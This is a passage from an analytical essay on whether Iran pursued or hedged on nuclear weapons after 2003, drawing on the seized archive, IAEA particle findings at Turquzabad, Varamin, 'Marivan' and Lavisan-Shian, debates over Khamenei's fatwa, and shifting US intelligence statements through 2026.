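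Iran still lacked the highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Hardly any centrifuges were running in 2003, and the plan included a budget for buying it abroad. The Harvard group was puzzled that Iran had decided to build bombs before it had a way to fuel them, and that it was preparing a large metal workshop without any known practice on uranium. Settling on a design also does not prove that it works, which may be why later IAEA reports indicated that Iran lacked a viable one.

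### What stopped in 2003

The archive supports the main finding of the 2007 US estimate, that Iran halted a government-directed weapons program in late 2003. According to the documents, Iran ordered the halt and stopped work on the large facilities. But the plan's leaders then held several meetings and agreed to keep working on the technical gaps. They planned to do some of this work openly, such as developing better ways to measure neutrons, by giving it a civilian explanation, and to hide the work that had no plausible one.

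Coordinated research on the remaining gaps weakens the estimate but does not refute it. Such research does not fit the US agencies' unqualified opening statement about a halt, but it supports the position of the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which had been less sure that the entire program had stopped. The documents do not show whether Iran had restarted by mid-2007, because they largely end in the mid-2000s.

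A full halt, in which Iran stopped all weapons research and let the teams disperse, is hard to reconcile with these meetings or with the computer modelling that the IAEA dated to between 2005 and 2009.

Iran may instead have stopped building weapons but preserved the skills. Israeli officials told the Harvard group, based on a source separate from the archive, that about 70 percent of the Amad staff had moved to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's later organization, SPND. The indexing of the files also suggests that Iran was preserving the skills. Governments do keep records of expensive projects they have abandoned, but Iran hid these files in trailers, which is unusual for such records.

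Albright's institute argues that Iran went further and continued the program in dispersed form and "in a reduced, more camouflaged manner" (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). Its best example is the enrichment plant at Fordow. It says the plant began as part of the Amad plan, under the name al Ghadir, to turn low-enriched uranium from Natanz into weapons-grade material, and that Iran kept building it in secret after 2003. If so, some of the secret enrichment work that the US agencies had counted as part of the weapons program continued after the halt. The IAEA confirms that Iran first told it about Fordow in September 2009, when construction was already well advanced, but has not adopted this account of the plant's origin in its findings on the four sites.

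Whether Iran was preserving skills or continuing the program depends on whether anyone still planned to build a weapon. Filling gaps in a weapon design goes beyond preserving skills, but the Harvard group saw nothing that set a new goal or date after 2003. Preserving skills therefore seems the better explanation for the work on the device itself. Fordow is stronger evidence that the program continued, though a state that was hedging would also have wanted such a plant.

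### How uranium particles serve as evidence

Environmental sampling let the inspectors check some of these claims without trusting the documents. Work with uranium scatters particles too small to see, and some usually survive cleaning. Inspectors wipe surfaces and collect dust, and laboratories measure the isotopes in individual particles. The results can show whether someone has processed, enriched or depleted the uranium. Uranium-236 is especially useful because it forms in reactors and is almost absent from natural ore.

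Sampling is limited as evidence of intent because particles show that uranium was present but not what anyone wanted it for. Inspectors may also still need documents or photographs to know where to look. Starting in 2019, the IAEA combined samples, documents and photographs in an investigation of four undeclared sites. In November 2024 its Board asked for a full assessment, which the agency delivered on May 31, 2025, as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

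### Turquzabad and Varamin

The second warehouse that Netanyahu named was at Turquzabad, in Tehran. The inspectors could not at first confirm his claim. From early November 2018 they watched on satellite images as workers scraped and landscaped the ground. In January 2019 the inspectors asked Iran whether it had kept nuclear material there, and Iran said no. The inspectors took samples the next month and found processed natural uranium, as well as particles of slightly depleted and low-enriched uranium.

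Iran said the site was a scrap yard and the particles might have come from equipment sold by a uranium plant at Bandar Abbas. But the particles lacked impurities that were common at that plant. The agency concluded that containers at Turquzabad had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both. It thinks workers dismantled some of the containers on the spot in 2018 and moved others intact. It does not know where their contents are. It also cannot explain some particles enriched to as much as 18 percent, which do not match the work it attributes to the other sites.

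The agency traced some of the containers to Varamin. According to the IAEA, this was an undeclared pilot plant that processed uranium ore into oxide between 1999 and 2003, and possibly also made small amounts of the gas used for enrichment. Operators shut it down in late 2003 and early 2004, and sorted the equipment and materials into 13 containers, calling five "essential" and eight "nonessential". One of the essential containers held small gas cylinders. The sorting suggests that the operators had not ruled out resuming work, since otherwise they would have had little reason to decide which equipment was essential.

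Iran refused access to Varamin in January 2020 and agreed to it that August. Samples from the site contained particles consistent with uranium processing. Iran said the site had made sodium sulfate until 2004, when production became uneconomic. Nothing in the samples, the satellite images or the agency's other information supported this. In 2015 the agency had reported no undeclared fuel cycle activities beyond those Iran had declared late. That conclusion no longer holds if the agency's assessment of Varamin is right. The agency also learned of plans for a larger plant, but does not know whether Iran built it.

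### "Marivan" and Lavisan-Shian

"Marivan" is the IAEA's name for an explosives site near Abadeh. In its 2015 assessment, the agency placed one large experiment there. It now assesses that Iran carried out several explosive tests at the site in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. This conflicts with Iran's 2015 denial that it had ever used a spherical arrangement. On April 15, 2003, Iran tested protective shielding for neutron detectors. The agency thinks the detectors were for later experiments with a small neutron source, which might have contained uranium, but it does not know whether those experiments took place.

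The inspectors located the site by matching photographs to satellite images, partly by the distinctive shape of the mountains, and checked the match when they visited in August 2020. The match is good evidence of where the photographs were taken, but weaker evidence of what the equipment was for. The samples contained depleted uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, Iran suggested that a mining operation run by another country in the 1960s and 1970s had left it, and the agency called this "possible". The agency did not accept Iran's claim that a small bunker had sheltered crews disposing of old munitions, because the crews could have stood farther away.

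At Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, the agency relied more on documents because Iran had demolished the buildings and cleared the ground by March 2004, leaving nothing to sample. The agency concluded that technicians had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal there at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources, which start a bomb's chain reaction when an explosion compresses them. It also concluded that Iran had tested such sources in small implosion systems on February 15 and July 3 that year. In 2015 the agency had reached no conclusion about neutron sources.

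The metal came from a batch of about 10 kilograms that the agency judged Iran had made at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. The agency reached that view mainly by comparing material analyses in the information it held with analyses Iran had supplied in 2003. A forger could have matched Iran's analyses only by having access to them or by chance. The inspectors searched the laboratory for the disc in 2020 and 2021 but did not find it, and they could not rule out that someone had melted it down.

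Iran had cleared or demolished much of the evidence at each site, according to the IAEA:

| Site | Clean-up or demolition | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | December 2003 to March 2004 | June 2004 |
| Varamin | January to May 2004 | 2020 |
| Turquzabad | July 2018 to February 2019 | February 2019 |
| "Marivan", support area | July to December 2019 | August 2020 |
| "Marivan", test area | December 2020 to January 2021 | August 2020, but not inside the bunker |

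### The missing uranium

A mistake in Iran's accounts gave the agency a check that did not depend on the archive. Between 1995 and 2000, the laboratory made almost all its metal from a single imported batch of uranium with a distinctive amount of uranium-236. Iran declared these experiments only in 2003. Inspectors then sealed the remaining metal and waste, but could not accurately measure the amount of uranium in the waste. In 2014 they re-evaluated the figures and found that any shortfall was within the measurement error.

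In March 2022 Iran dissolved what it had declared as 302.7 kilograms of this uranium at its conversion plant in Isfahan. The share of uranium-236 in the tank was lower than in the laboratory's material, because uranium without the marker had mixed in. This allowed the inspectors to calculate how much had come from the laboratory:

uranium from the laboratory = total uranium in the tank × (uranium-236 share in the tank ÷ uranium-236 share in the laboratory's material)

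To take an invented example, if the tank held 300 kilograms and the marker had fallen to 90 percent of its original share, only 270 kilograms would have come from the laboratory. The actual measurements showed that the waste had contained less uranium than Iran declared in 2003, and the gap was now much too large to be measurement error. Iran objected that the material had been under the agency's seal the whole time. The seals rule out a loss after 2003, but not a false declaration before inspectors applied them.

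The shortfall means Iran had more uranium metal available than the 10 kilograms the agency had linked to Lavisan-Shian. Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024 and withdrew the correction in October. The agency does not know whether Iran used up the missing uranium, mixed it with declared stock or still has it outside safeguards. It also found the same isotopic fingerprint in particles from Turquzabad, so chemical and isotopic evidence links the warehouse to the laboratory without relying on documents.

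### Iran's reply

The Permanent Mission of Iran replied on June 3 that the agency had relied on forged documents and photographs from Israel, which it called Iran's "arch enemy". Israel had an interest in the outcome, and the inspectors' photographs and information about activities in 2003 are only as reliable as their sources. But Israel could not have forged the inspectors' measurements at Isfahan, so Iran had to explain the particles separately, and it attributed them to sabotage.

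At a meeting in Tehran on May 28, 2025, Iranian officials described a secret network of Iranians, some with dual nationality, that had worked with citizens of at least three other countries. They suggested the network had planted uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin. As evidence they gave official documents in Farsi, Western media material and printouts of two emails. The IAEA considered the claim unsubstantiated. It noted that Turquzabad had security cameras, yet Iran had no footage of any sabotage. Iran said it had installed the cameras only after Netanyahu's speech, but the agency said published photographs, some from Iranian media, showed them there earlier. Iran denied that such photographs existed and complained that nobody had shown them to Iranian officials.

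The fingerprint is a bigger problem for the sabotage theory. To plant matching particles, saboteurs would have needed uranium from the same imported batch, and the agency had kept Iran's declared remainder under seal since 2003. They might have obtained some abroad or from the missing material, but Iran has offered no evidence that they did. However, Iran said it had not heard about the match before, and the agency acknowledged that it had told Iran only recently. The agency's case is weaker at Varamin, because there the agency needs the disputed information to explain what the particles mean.

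Iran's remaining objection was that the Board had closed these matters in 2015. Arnold and colleagues had already rejected that reading in 2019, arguing that the agency still had a duty to pursue new information about undeclared material. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* makes the same distinction, arguing that Iran could account for its uranium without confessing to a weapons program. This is right, because a state must still account for its uranium to inspectors even after the Board stops asking about its purpose.

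Iran had more reason to complain that the agency had declared Lavisan-Shian and "Marivan" to be "no longer outstanding" and then written several pages about them. The IAEA's February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), explains that the agency dropped its questions about Lavisan-Shian because further efforts were unlikely to achieve anything, not because it had changed its mind. The Board had also asked about "past and present outstanding issues". Even so, "no longer outstanding" poorly described a question the agency had given up trying to answer.

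### What the agency and the Board found

The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, "Marivan" and other possible sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran "until the early 2000s" (quoted in Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). According to the agency, Iran stored what was left of that program at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The agency had no credible indications that such a program was still running. Albright and his co-authors objected that the agency had neither named the Amad plan nor considered about 15 other major sites in the archive, and that the word "structured" obscured Iran's work after 2003.

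On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. In its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board cited Iran's failure since 2019 to give "full and timely cooperation regarding undeclared nuclear material and activities at multiple undeclared locations". The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, and that the agency's inability to confirm the program's peaceful nature raised questions for the Security Council. It deferred a formal report to the Council.

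The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb or had decided to build one. It mentioned the growing stock of highly enriched uranium as a concern in the resolution's preamble, but not as a ground for non-compliance. The Board told Iran to explain the uranium particles at two sites, disclose where the material and contaminated equipment were, and give inspectors the records and access they needed. Iran could have done all of this while still wanting a bomb, or refused because the answers would have exposed a program it had given up twenty years earlier.

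## Orders, statements and institutions: was Iran hedging?

While inspectors traced Iran's uranium, scholars argued about what Iran's leaders wanted, using as evidence the leaders' orders, their statements about the bomb, and the organizations they kept going. Several of the best-known studies concluded that Iran was hedging, but they differ on when the hedging began and what the word means.

### What counts as hedging

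The usual definition of hedging comes from Ariel Levite's 2002–03 article *Never Say Never Again*. Levite, who was also a senior official at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission from 2002, wanted to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s had never appeared. Part of his answer was that many states stop somewhere between pursuing a bomb and renouncing it. Such a state keeps, or at least appears to keep, "a viable option for the relatively rapid acquisition of nuclear weapons", using its own technology to produce them within several weeks to a few years.

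This is a broad definition, since it covers both a state that is bluffing and a state that is years away from a weapon. Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, counts about thirty countries that have had some latent capability since the Second World War. Ten went on to acquire nuclear weapons, and nearly all the others, including Sweden and Japan, hedged in some way. Calling Iran a hedger is therefore little help in predicting what it will do next. But the definition excludes a state that is carrying out an order to build weapons, so if the seized archive is genuine, Iran was not hedging in the last years of the Amad plan.

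Levite did not explain how an outsider could recognize a hedger, as Bowen and Moran (2015), in *Living with nuclear hedging*, pointed out. They defined hedging as "nuclear latency with intent" and looked for evidence of it in Iran's capabilities, its leaders' account of the program at home, and its diplomacy. In April 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, although Russia was going to build and fuel its next reactors. Its politicians presented nuclear technology as a sovereign right, and they agreed on the civil program but not on a military one. From 2002 to 2012 its diplomats repeatedly accepted talks, withdrew, and made new proposals while the program advanced. (Bowen and Moran also blame Western governments, above all the Bush administration for dismissing an Iranian offer of a wide-ranging bargain in 2003.)

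Most of this evidence would look the same if Iran had been secretly building a bomb, since a government doing that would also have too many centrifuges, talk about its rights and negotiate to gain time. Iran's restraint is more informative. In 2012 Israeli officials signaled that they would not tolerate a stockpile of 240 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran then converted some of its stock into an oxide unsuitable for weapons. Bowen and Moran saw this as a hedger's balancing act, because a hedger must be close enough to a bomb to impress other states but not so close that it invites an attack. The conversion shows at least that Iran could be deterred in 2012, though a state planning a later dash for a bomb would also have tried to avoid an attack before it was ready.

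Bowen and Moran also leave "intent" unclear. They ask for evidence of "proliferation intentions", which could mean an intention to acquire the bomb or an intention to be able to acquire it. Under the first meaning, a hedger is a state that is building a bomb slowly. A state could hedge in the second sense for decades without ever wanting a bomb. They describe a hedging strategy that ran through the decade after 2003, rather than drawing a sharp line at that year, and they expected it to continue at a lower level under the nuclear deal.

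In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, distinguishes hedging from three ways of actively pursuing a weapon: sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. A sprinter builds as fast as it can, a hider tries to finish before anyone notices, and a sheltered pursuer builds while a powerful patron still protects it. His later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, also divides the hedgers into three types. Technical hedgers have much of the technology but no pressing reason to use it. Insurance hedgers, such as Japan and Germany, worry that the United States may abandon them, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. Hard hedgers are on the threshold of a weapon and lack only domestic agreement that they should build one. The Arms Control Association's review of the book, also titled *Seeking the Bomb*, quotes a phrase describing their position: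 "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". PIR Center's *Seeking the bomb or a bomb option* lists Iran as a hard hedger in Narang's scheme.

By these definitions the Amad plan was hiding, and Iran became a hedger when the plan stopped. Showing that Iran had returned to active pursuit would require evidence that its factions had agreed to build a weapon, which is much harder to observe than a new cascade. The archive suggests that they may have agreed once before. The committee that reportedly approved five weapons included Mohammad Khatami and Hassan Rouhani, neither known as a hardliner. If the factions did agree then, their consensus broke down in 2003 under outside pressure, and different pressure might restore it.

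Michael Eisenstadt, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, gives a more complicated chronology. He thinks Iran began hedging tentatively in 1984, ran a crash weapons program from 1999 to 2003, and may have hoped to make a bomb in secret until the enrichment plant at Fordow was exposed in 2009. In his view, Iran settled on hedging only after that. The main disagreement is therefore about 2003 to 2009, the six years after the halt.

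### The ruling against nuclear weapons

Iranian officials often answered suspicion by citing a fatwa, or religious ruling, by Ali Khamenei. According to *Nuclear Fatwa* (Eisenstadt and Khalaji, 2011), he reportedly issued it orally in October 2003 and forbade the "production" and "use" of weapons of mass destruction "in any form". In August 2005 Iran told the IAEA that "the production, stockpiling, and use of nuclear weapons are forbidden under Islam" and that it would never acquire them. In a later speech to a disarmament conference in Tehran, Khamenei spoke of the dangers of producing and stockpiling such weapons but seemed to describe only their use as forbidden.

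The date of the ban is also in doubt. The Berkley Center's *Religion and the Iranian Nuclear Question* traces the ban to Khamenei's predecessor, Ruhollah Khomeini, after the 1979 revolution. The date affects Eisenstadt's argument that Iran ran its crash program "despite the alleged ban". If Khomeini had already banned the bomb, Iran violated the ban for years. If the ban dates from October 2003, Iran issued it in the same month that it ordered the halt, as one would expect if the ruling was sincere, but also if the government was rushing to look innocent.

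The ruling's scope is just as uncertain. A ban on production and use might have allowed the computer modelling that the IAEA dated to 2005–2009. In Eisenstadt's 2023 description, the fatwa also bans research, which would make that modelling a violation. Without an agreed text, nobody can say which version is correct. None of the reported versions forbids enriching uranium, so a state could hedge without violating the ruling.

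In RUSI's *To Be or Not to Be*, Ali Ansari doubted that there was a fatwa at all "in any meaningful form". Clerics normally write a fatwa in answer to a question and support it from scripture. Khamenei had never called his remarks a fatwa, his website did not list them as one, and nobody since 2003 had thought it useful to write down a ruling on such a serious matter. Other senior ayatollahs had put their bans in writing. A fact check reposted by Hot Air as *Did Iran's supreme leader issue a fatwa against the development of nuclear* (2013) objects that the Shiite tradition gives oral and written opinions equal weight. The missing text is odd, but it does not prove that the ruling was invented.

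Ansari's comparison with Khomeini's death sentence on the novelist Salman Rushdie is more damaging. Khamenei, then Iran's president, suggested that an apology would lift it, and Khomeini firmly corrected him. After Khomeini died, Iranian diplomats spent years telling foreigners that his fatwa was a religious matter that did not bind the state, and in 1998 the government agreed not to pursue it. After that, Iran could hardly offer another supreme leader's fatwa as a guarantee.

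Khamenei could also have changed his mind. Eisenstadt and Khalaji note that Khomeini reversed himself on taxes, conscription and women's suffrage, and held that the state could suspend even the basic duties of Islam if its interests required it. Their most relevant example is chemical weapons, which Khomeini apparently considered forbidden during the war with Iraq. He reportedly gave way near the end, when Iranians feared gas attacks on their cities. Iran is thought to have then built a small chemical weapons capability, though there is no evidence that Iran used it.

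The Berkley Center draws the opposite lesson from the same war. It notes that Iran did not respond in kind to Iraqi gas attacks that, by its figures, killed or injured more than 50,000 Iranian troops, and that Iran is not known to have chemical weapons. Eisenstadt and Khalaji give a simpler explanation for the restraint, that Iran had no such weapons for most of the war. If their account of Khomeini's reversal is right, a religious ban gave way under the kind of threat that might lead a government to want a nuclear weapon.

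Some scholars still argue that the fatwa legally binds the Iranian state. MEMRI's *Khamenei's Nuclear Fatwa, Once Again*, a skeptical review, describes a book that makes this case. The political argument for taking the fatwa seriously is stronger. Mehdi Khalaji, who trained in the seminaries of Qom, thinks a supreme leader could reverse the ruling, but in WGBH's *Iran's Nuclear Fatwa* (2012) he argues that officials made a reversal harder every time they cited it. Eisenstadt adds that the ruling may have given the regime's supporters inside Iran a religious reason to accept the halt. These arguments make the ruling reasonable evidence that Khamenei wanted the weapons work stopped in 2003, but much weaker evidence of what he would have done if Iran's survival had been at stake.

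### What became of the weapons team

Israel says most of the Amad staff moved to SPND, the defense research organization that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh founded after the halt. Eisenstadt writes that Iran is believed to have kept the design teams together for further weapons-related research. His source is a book by David Albright and colleagues, who also worked from the archive, so his account does not independently confirm Israel's.

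The obvious explanation is that Iran wanted to preserve the team's expertise. Documents can record the dimensions of a bomb core but are a poor substitute for engineers who have worked together on compressing one. Keeping such a group employed is also cheap and easy to hide.

SPND might also have been an ordinary military laboratory. A defense ministry that cancels a large project has to do something with its physicists and explosives engineers, especially if it fears that they will emigrate or talk. Fakhrizadeh himself said that Iran needed to work on "nuclear defense" because nuclear technology was spreading in the Middle East. He may have meant protecting people from radiation or building a deterrent. (Iran had explained the earlier Physics Research Centre in similar terms.)

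A list of employees cannot settle whether SPND was doing conventional work or preserving a weapons team. Work orders, budgets and reporting lines would be more useful, particularly if they showed the former Amad engineers working through the gaps left in the bomb design, or a deadline for finishing. The public record up to 2023 contains nothing of the kind. Both explanations could also be true, since a laboratory can do conventional work in most years and still hold a weapons team in reserve, which would be hedging. SPND is therefore fairly good evidence that Iran kept some of the skills for a bomb, but poor evidence that anyone had decided to use them.

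### Officials who said Iran could build a bomb

Iranian leaders denied wanting nuclear weapons but regularly reminded people they could have them. In 2005 the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani told visiting American experts that once Iran could enrich uranium it needed nothing else, because "our neighbors will be able to draw the proper conclusions". Khamenei said in 2013 that Iran did not want to build atomic weapons, but that if it did, "no power could stop us". Around the time of the failed 2021 and 2022 talks on restoring the nuclear deal, the former foreign minister Kamal Kharazi and the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, both said Iran now had the technical capacity to build a bomb. Mahmoud Alavi, a former intelligence minister, said Iran might reconsider the fatwa in some circumstances.

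The claims about capacity were only partly true, since Iran still lacked some of the skills for weaponization. According to Eisenstadt, US intelligence thought that, with enough weapons-grade uranium, Iran might need a few months to make a device that a boat or plane could carry. Israeli military intelligence thought it would need up to two years to make one for a missile. Both periods fit Levite's definition of hedging, but the longer one would allow much more warning.

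The statements make more sense as threats or as bargaining. Rafsanjani's remark is close to a textbook account of latent deterrence, in which a state gets some of the benefit of a bomb by letting others know it could build one. Kharazi and Eslami may have wanted to win more concessions in a new deal. Both uses depend on the audience believing that Iran could build a bomb, but neither requires a plan to build one. A government that was secretly assembling a weapon would have had good reason to keep its officials quiet about the subject. The statements are therefore evidence of hedging, but weak evidence, because the officials who gave the interviews might not have known about a secret program.

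Eisenstadt emphasizes that Kharazi and Eslami did not mention the fatwa. This is weak evidence, since they were discussing what Iran was able to do rather than what it was allowed to do. Alavi's remark is stronger evidence because he treated the ban as dependent on circumstances.

Khamenei also gave practical reasons for not wanting a bomb. He said in 2004 that Iran had been defeating the United States for 25 years without one, and that the Soviet Union had collapsed despite having so many. But in 2011, as the Libyan government fought a rebellion, he mocked it for having surrendered its nuclear program in return for Western incentives, "the way you give a lollipop to a child". Eisenstadt thinks Khamenei meant that giving up the program showed weakness, not that a bomb would have saved the Libyan regime. That interpretation fits all three remarks and his later acceptance of the 2015 deal.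 It implies that he wanted to keep the program but was in no hurry to turn it into a weapon.

### The two cases

The best argument that Iran was hedging is that it halted its organized weapons effort in 2003 and agreed to limits on enrichment in 2013 and 2015, each time keeping its knowledge and much of its equipment. Eisenstadt argues that if Iran's leaders had learned from Libya that they urgently needed a bomb, they would have tried to build one instead of signing those agreements. Bowen and Moran's account can also explain why Iran advertised its progress, since an option frightens other countries only if they know about it.

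Iran's slow progress toward a bomb is weaker evidence of hedging than it looks, because a state that is trying and failing to build one can take just as long as a state that is hedging. Narang, in the introduction to *Seeking the Bomb* (excerpted on Perlego), writes that hedgers do not fail to develop weapons but "intentionally choose to not try, yet". Eisenstadt says Iran may have the longest-running nuclear weapons program that has never produced a bomb, but he attributes this partly to staff shortages, technical bottlenecks, poor management, sanctions and sabotage.

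The case for a disguised program comes mainly from Albright and his colleagues, who argue that Iran made the Amad plan smaller and harder to see but never gave it up. Drawing on their work, Eisenstadt lists what Iran reportedly did after 2003. The list includes the computer modelling that the IAEA found, design work on a neutron source between 2006 and 2010, and the receipt of software and weapons data from North Korea in 2010 or 2011. Iran apparently kept the work that had a cover story or was unlikely to be noticed, and it would not have needed to choose so carefully if it had lost interest in a bomb.

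Some of these reports go further than the inspectors' findings of 2015. A hedging state would also have had to keep its research quiet, so the choice of what to continue tells us that Iran feared exposure without telling us what it was protecting. The two sides interpret much of the other evidence differently as well:

| Fact | If Iran was hedging | If the program was disguised | Evidence that would help |
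|---|---|---|---|
| Iran kept the Amad records | It was insuring against a future need | It expected to resume the work | Signs that engineers used or updated the files |
| Some weapons research continued after 2003 | Scientists were keeping up their skills | Managers were completing the design | Orders, budgets and deadlines |
| Iran hid Fordow until 2009 | It wanted a plant that could survive an attack | It wanted a secret source of weapons-grade uranium | Plans for what the plant would produce |
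| Iran accepted limits in 2013 and 2015 | It could afford to wait | It was buying time | Secret work while the limits were in force |

Fordow is the hardest of these facts to reconcile with hedging. A secret plant cannot deter an enemy or win concessions, so Bowen and Moran's explanation for Iran's openness does not apply to Fordow before 2009. Iran might have wanted a protected reserve in case someone bombed Natanz, but it might equally have wanted to make weapons-grade uranium there secretly, as Albright's institute believes. Eisenstadt's chronology fits Fordow better than a clean switch to hedging in 2003 does, because he allows that Iran may have kept looking for a secret route to a weapon until it was caught.

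Hedging is the better explanation of Iran's conduct from 2009 to 2023. Iran enriched openly, traded limits for sanctions relief, and left no public evidence of a new order to build a weapon. But it may not have hedged by preference. Eisenstadt thinks Iran's leaders probably concluded that foreign intelligence services had penetrated the program too deeply for a secret dash to a bomb to succeed. If that was the reason, Iran might have abandoned hedging as soon as it found a way to work undetected.

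### Whose intent?

Both cases treat Iran as a single decision-maker. Eisenstadt describes a system in which some officials wanted a bomb, others would accept limits in return for an end to sanctions and isolation, and major decisions generally required a consensus. Hedging was acceptable to both factions because hardliners got a growing program and their opponents avoided the consequences of building a weapon. On this account, hedging may have been a compromise that few people in Tehran would have chosen, and the question of what Iran intended by it may have no single answer.

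Bowen and Moran repeat the saying that Tehran has many decision-shapers but only one decision-maker, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. In 2011 Eisenstadt and Khalaji went further, writing that Iranian decisions bore "the imprint of one man's personality and politics", unaffected by other men or institutions. This is hard to reconcile with the consensus Eisenstadt described in 2023. Perhaps Khamenei had the final word but preferred not to use it against a powerful faction. If so, he could have left the question of whether to build a bomb open for years, and even a complete record of his conversations might not have contained an answer.

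In 2015 Rafsanjani gave a more useful description of what Iranian leaders may have had in mind. He said that when the program began in the 1980s, they wanted the possibility of a bomb in case their enemy used a nuclear weapon. The basic policy was always peaceful, he said, but they never forgot that if Iran were threatened and it became imperative, they should be able to "go down the other path". This history of the program is too favorable to Iran because it leaves out the Amad plan. But it describes a real conditional intention, and Iran's leaders need not have agreed on the condition. One might have built a bomb only if Iraq or Israel threatened to use one, another after a conventional attack, and a third as soon as it seemed safe to try.

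A change of leaders could therefore change Iran's intent without any change in its centrifuges. Eisenstadt warned in 2023 that Khamenei had promoted a generation of hardliners whose commitment to hedging was uncertain. After Khamenei died in the attack of February 2026, his son and successor, Mojtaba, had to decide whether to reaffirm his father's ruling (The National, *Did Ali Khamenei's nuclear fatwa die with him*, 2026).

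## Judgments of intent from 2024 to the wars of 2025 and 2026

The US intelligence agencies never publicly concluded that Ali Khamenei had ordered a bomb after 2003. But their wording began to shift well before the first war. In their annual threat assessment of February 2024, they wrote that Iran was "not currently undertaking the key nuclear weapons-development activities" it would need for a testable device. In a July 2024 report to Congress, they left that sentence out and wrote that Iran had taken steps that "better position it to produce a nuclear device, if it chooses to do so". That November they told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

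The November wording covers less than February's, though it sounds as reassuring. A state can model a bomb core or test a detonator without building a weapon. Axios had reported in June 2024 that American and Israeli officials were looking into computer modelling by Iranian scientists that might be useful for a bomb. The agencies did not publicly explain why they changed the wording, but this modelling may have been the reason. If they took it seriously, they could no longer rule out key development work, though they could still write that Iran was not building a weapon.

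In February 2025 the New York Times reported on intelligence from the last months of the Biden administration about a secret team of Iranian scientists. Officials it quoted said the team was exploring a quicker route to a cruder bomb, which might take months rather than a year if Iran's leaders decided to go ahead, but that Khamenei had not decided to do so. If the report was right, Iran was trying to shorten the time it would need to turn uranium into a bomb, which breakout estimates leave out. That would have been a more worrying kind of hedging than stockpiling uranium, though governments also make plans they never carry out.

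Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate on March 25, 2025, that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. In their written assessment, U.S. intelligence agencies added that "pressure has probably built on him to do so". Gabbard also said that a taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public had weakened in Iran. The agencies were fairly firm about what Khamenei had decided so far but warned that he might change his mind.

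### Israel's case for the first war

Israel attacked less than three months later, on June 13. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps it had never taken before to turn its uranium into weapons, and might have a bomb within a year or even a few months. The Israeli military claimed Iran had made concrete progress on components for a bomb.

American officials did not fully accept these factual claims. The Wall Street Journal reported that US officials who had seen Israel's new intelligence were not persuaded that it showed Iran had decided to build a bomb. CNN reported an American estimate that Iran was up to three years from being able to make a weapon and deliver it to a target. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a nuclear weapon.

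Israel published too little of its evidence for outsiders to settle the matter. Israel and the United States had both seen signs that Iranian scientists were researching weapons problems, and they may have disagreed more about what to call this work than about what it involved. Israel treated it as the start of weaponization, while the United States still saw no order to build a weapon.

President Trump sided with Israel, saying on June 17 that he did not care what Gabbard had told the Senate and that Iran had been very close to a weapon. Three days later Gabbard wrote that Iran could produce one "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish the assembly, and she accused journalists of taking her testimony out of context. Her two statements are compatible, because her testimony concerned whether Khamenei had decided to build a weapon and her later statement concerned how quickly Iran could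 build one if he did. But the later statement made the same program sound much more alarming to the public.

American bombers struck Iran on June 21 in Operation Midnight Hammer. The next day, an interviewer asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether Khamenei had ordered weaponization. Rubio called the question irrelevant because Iran had everything it needed for a bomb. He thought the United States should not tolerate that capability, whatever Iran had decided. His position was a judgment about how much risk to accept, not a dispute over the intelligence, so better information about Khamenei's orders would not have changed it.

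### What Gabbard wrote and what she read aloud

After the second war began on February 28, 2026, the American government had to explain why a program it claimed to have destroyed was an urgent threat again. On March 4 Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Grossi had said the day before that the IAEA had no evidence of Iran building one. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) quotes both men and describes the March 18 Senate hearing where Gabbard presented the intelligence agencies' view.

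Gabbard's office had sent the Senate committee a written statement the night before. It published the text as ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). It also published what she actually read, to the Senate on March 18 (Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*) and to the House on March 19 (Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). The three texts differ on Iran:

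| Date in March 2026 | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Grossi | "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb" |
| March 4 | Trump | "If we didn't hit within two weeks, they would've had a nuclear weapon" |
| March 18, written | Gabbard | Enrichment "was obliterated", with "no efforts since then to try to rebuild" it |
| March 18, read to the Senate | Gabbard | Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure" |
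| March 19, read to the House | Gabbard | The same, and Iran "maintained the intention to rebuild" its enrichment capability |

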